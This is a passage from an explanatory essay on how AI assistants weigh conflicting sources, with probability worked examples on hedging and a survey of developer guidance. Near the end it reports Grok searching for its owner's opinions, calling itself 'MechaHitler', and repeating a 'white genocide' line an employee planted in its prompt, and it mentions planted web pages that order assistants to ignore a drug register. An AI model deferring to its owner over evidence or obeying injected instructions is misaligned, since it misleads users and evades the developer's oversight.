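| Does the vacuum cleaner last? | Yes (the maker) | No (most reviews) | Depends on how the owners came to report | The maker claims it does, and many owners disagree |

Authority first works well for the drug because the date records the regulator's own act. It works badly for the missile, even though the attacking government knows better than anyone what it launched. How strong the evidence from a government's statement is depends on whether it denies or admits the attack. Suppose a guilty government would deny such an attack 95% of the time and admit it 5% of the time, while an innocent one would deny it 99.9% of the time and admit it 0.1% of the time. A denial then favours innocence by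 only 1.05 to 1, while an admission favours guilt by 50 to 1.

Someone who defends the authority-first rule could reply that a government with so much to hide isn't a real authority on the attack, and that the CDC stopped being one on vaccines when its leadership changed. That is reasonable, but it requires judging each source's interests and competence before deferring to it, which is most of what weighing sources involves. Deferring without that judgment is still a useful shortcut for approval dates, court verdicts and other official acts, where usually only one source could be the authority.

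The majority is probably right about vaccines, because most medical organisations that write about them have reviewed the research, but it would be right about the missile only by luck. Reporting the disagreement is sensible in the first hours after such an attack, when nobody outside the two armies has examined the site. If the assistant kept reporting it after investigators had identified the missile, any government could make a proven attack look disputed just by denying it. Reporting disagreement also doesn't help with the hot-dog hoax, because there is no disagreement to report when the only page on the subject is false.

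Weighing gives the most defensible answer in each row, but it is the hardest for the assistant to apply. The assistant has to trace pages to their origins, which often isn't possible, and then judge how much each one should count. The experiments with impossible statistics suggest that models make this judgment unreliably.

### Whether a vacuum cleaner lasts

Suppose a company advertises its cordless vacuum as "built to last", and a shopper asks an assistant whether it will still work after five years. The company is the authoritative source on the price, battery capacity and warranty length. It also ran the laboratory tests and handles the repairs, so we might expect it to know best how long the vacuum lasts.

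But its warranty covers only two years. An owner whose machine dies in the fourth year may throw it away and buy another brand without the company ever hearing about it. The company also has little reason to publish the bad results it does know about. Professional reviewers have no such reason to hold back, but someone who tests a machine for two weeks can judge its suction and noise, not its lifespan.

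Each owner sees only one machine, so the assistant needs reports from many. Suppose a consumer organisation picks 20 people at random from everyone who bought the machine at least five years ago, and 9 of the machines still work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model is either durable, with 80% of machines surviving five years, or flimsy, with 40% surviving. The survey favours flimsy by

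(0.4^9 × 0.6^11) / (0.8^9 × 0.2^11) = 0.5^9 × 3^11

which is about 346 to 1. The advertisement barely changes this. If the company would call the machine long-lasting 95% of the time when it is durable and 80% of the time when it is flimsy, its claim favours durable by about 1.2 to 1.

Assistants are more likely to find customer reviews than a random survey. Suppose 20 owners have written reviews after five years, and once again 11 report a broken machine and 9 a working one. People with a broken machine have more reason to write. If they are four times as likely to write, half of the reviews of a durable machine will be complaints, because the 20% of owners whose machines broke will write as many reviews as the 80% whose machines didn't. For a flimsy machine, the share of complaints would be about 86% (2.4 / 2.8). Eleven complaints out of 20 is close to the share expected for the durable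 machine, and the reviews favour durable over flimsy by about 210 to 1.

The same number of broken machines therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the owners came to report. An assistant that followed the majority of reviews would call this machine flimsy when the evidence strongly suggests it isn't. The owners may be honest and independent of one another, so checking for copied text wouldn't reveal the problem.

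An assistant seldom knows how much more often unhappy owners write reviews, but it can compare the machine with similar models on the same shopping site. If 55% of long-term reviews report a breakdown for this model and 85% do for a similar one, this model is probably sturdier, since the tendency of unhappy owners to write more often should affect both about equally. The assistant should also ignore reviews from the first week of ownership, which contain no information about the fifth year, and look for signs that a seller bought praise or a competitor planted complaints.

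No owner can know yet whether a model that went on sale last year will last five years. The company's tests may then be the best evidence available, and a long warranty is better evidence than a slogan because the company pays if the machine breaks. The assistant could say so to the shopper, and give the warranty period and the record of the company's previous model.

### When to commit and when to hedge

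After weighing the sources, an assistant can commit to the best-supported answer or hedge, for instance by giving both dates. Let p be the probability that the favoured source is right, L the cost to the user of a false answer, and c the cost of a hedged one. The cost c covers the extra reading and the trouble of settling the question some other way. A committed answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the assistant should commit when

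(1 − p) × L < c

If L is 10 and c is 1, committing is better when p is above 90%. In the earlier calculation, the register's date had a 91% probability if all ten articles shared one origin. The expected loss from committing would then be about 0.9, slightly less than the loss of 1 from hedging, so the assistant should answer 12 March. If the articles had three separate origins, the probability would be 71% and the expected loss about 2.9, so it should hedge.

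For someone who wants the date for a pub quiz, the loss from a false answer, L, might be only 2. With c still at 1, the assistant should commit above 50%. The more likely of two possible dates always has a probability of at least 50%, so the assistant should give that one. For a patient asking whether two medicines are safe together, L might be 1,000, and the assistant should commit only above 99.9%. Below that, it should refer the patient to a pharmacist.

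OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives much the same advice in words. Its rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. It names two considerations, the assistant's uncertainty and the harm a wrong answer could cause, which correspond to 1 − p and L. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

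Unlike this ranking, the formula simplifies by giving every hedged answer the same penalty. "I think it was 12 March" does more harm if the true date is 15 March than if it is 12 March. Suppose the five outcomes have penalties of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 10. The expected penalty for committing is 10 × (1 − p), and for hedging it is p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p. With these values, committing is better than hedging when p is above five-sixths, or about 83%, and hedging is better than giving no answer when p is above 50%. If three sources give three different dates and none has a probability above 50%, the assistant does better not to pick one.

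The penalties in this calculation are invented, and models often misjudge probabilities, so an assistant shouldn't treat 89% and 91% as meaningfully different. The calculation is more useful for showing how much the threshold should change with the stakes. An assistant that hedges as much on pub quiz questions as on questions about medicines is hedging too much on the first, too little on the second, or both. Constant hedging also makes each warning less useful, because readers can't tell serious doubts from routine ones.

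### Hedging and false balance

False balance means presenting a weak position as if it were about as well supported as a strong one. The chatbots that described Pravda articles as one side of "conflicting reports" did this, and an assistant would do the same if it told a parent only that the CDC and paediatricians disagree about vaccines and autism.

The formula discourages hedging on settled questions only if L, the penalty for a false answer, is not set too high. If the probability that vaccines don't cause autism is 99.9%, L is 10 and the penalty for a hedge is 1, the expected penalty for committing is only 0.01. But a parent's decision about vaccination has high stakes, so someone might set L at 10,000. The expected penalty for committing then rises to 10, and hedging has the lower expected penalty even though decades of research have answered the question.

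The error is leaving c at 1. An unjustified hedge can also do serious harm, because a parent who reads that the question is open may skip a measles vaccine. If that raises c to 100, the assistant should commit when its confidence is above 99%, and it does. On questions where doubt leads people to act, c has to include the harm from that doubt.

An assistant can also mention a disagreement without treating the sides as equal. It could write that the CDC's page now describes a link as not ruled out, but that studies of millions of children have found none. The parent learns why the official page differs from the doctor's advice and still gets an answer. For the drug, the assistant could give 12 March and add that several news stories have 15 March. An extra clause takes little time to read. If that lowers c to 0.2 while L stays at 10, leaving out the conflict makes sense only when the assistant's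 confidence is above 98%.

An assistant that avoids hedging should still report real disputes, such as the one between the WHO and aerosol scientists in July 2020. To distinguish that dispute from the CDC's later break with outside scientists over vaccines, the assistant has to compare the evidence as well as note who disagrees with whom. The WHO's critics had a physical explanation that the WHO hadn't answered, while the CDC had no important new study.

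### What AI developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the Grok assistant, have all published instructions that affect how their models handle conflicting sources.

The October 2025 Model Spec tells ChatGPT to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". Where there are several significant views, the assistant should give each attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how much evidence supports it. Where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". This rule comes nearest to weighing sources by competence and independence.

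The Spec's section on objectivity, though, doesn't distinguish a view that many people reached independently from one that they copied. Widespread acceptance can also conflict with the evidence, as it did over airborne transmission of COVID-19, and the Spec doesn't state which should count for more.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard such conflicts are. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. The approved answer comes from a web search and gives about 6.97 million, which the website Worldometer derived from United Nations data. The rejected answer gives 6.11 million from the 2022 national census, with the comment that this knowledge is probably out of date. The census is the original record of a count, while Worldometer is a secondary source. The higher figure, for January 2025, exceeds the census by 14%, far more than a population normally grows in two or three years, so the difference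 must come mainly from the sources' methods. A better answer would give both figures and explain that one is a count and the other an estimate.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates to the Model Spec on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The August update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for leading questions, such as why a country bombed its own monastery. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a developer or user can change only with an explicit instruction.

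Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026), goes further in allowing the model to depart from official positions. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". Claude should also be sceptical of unreliable websites and treat instructions in search results as information, not commands. It should therefore not obey a planted page that orders assistants to ignore the drug register.

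This too comes closest to weighing, and it explicitly rules out unconditional deference to authority. It suits the CDC case well. But a model may overrule a correct official source for a poor reason, so much depends on how well it can tell good reasons from bad ones. Askell and colleagues say Anthropic might separately provide guidance on weighting search results of differing reliability. Anthropic may use some of its guidelines in training without publishing them widely, so outsiders can read the principle but may not be able to see how much weight each kind of source gets.

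Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, but its constitution says rules make more sense when errors would be very harmful, when judgement may not be robust enough, or when not having a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Conflicts between sources often meet the last two conditions, because repetition easily sways models and people plant pages to exploit this. This reasoning makes a good case for a firm default on some claims, such as taking approval dates from the regulator unless a specific document contradicts it.

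xAI has published changes to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. A version from May 2025 warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025). In early July, xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. On 11 July, a new version told it not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* recounts. Four days later, xAI restored an earlier prompt. These instructions are more than a year old and changed several times within weeks, so they are a poor guide to how Grok works now.

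It is good advice not to trust secondary sources blindly, and fact-checkers would agree with it. Assuming bias is riskier, because although an opinion column reflects its writer's views, a model could easily become just as suspicious of a reporter's account of a council meeting. The instruction also singles out the media, but a company's press release or a minister's post can be just as biased.

For contentious subjects, Grok 4's prompt called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. This is close to reporting the disagreement. Gathering stakeholders' views is a reasonable way to start on a question about immigration policy. It is a poor way to find out who launched a missile, because stakeholders have an interest in the outcome and, in the monastery case, would include the government that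 fired it.

Grok's behaviour in July 2025 didn't match this instruction. Its logs showed that it searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, on questions about abortion and free speech, though nothing in the prompt told it to. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI explained that when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what the company or Musk might have said. In effect, it was following authority first, but the authority had no special competence on the subject. xAI responded by adding a line to the prompt that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

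The same statement describes a small case of circular reporting. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" in early July, and the name became a viral meme. When users later asked for its surname, Grok had none, so it searched the web and found the meme. Its answer was therefore based on its own earlier output, and a preference for widely repeated pages would have made this more likely.

Developers can change a system prompt quickly and with little effort, which helps them correct such mistakes but also makes abuse easier. The Decoder reports that in May 2025 a single employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated it in public. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment doesn't cover businesses that build their own assistants on OpenAI's models,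 and the Spec allows them to give an assistant a point of view that users may not know about.
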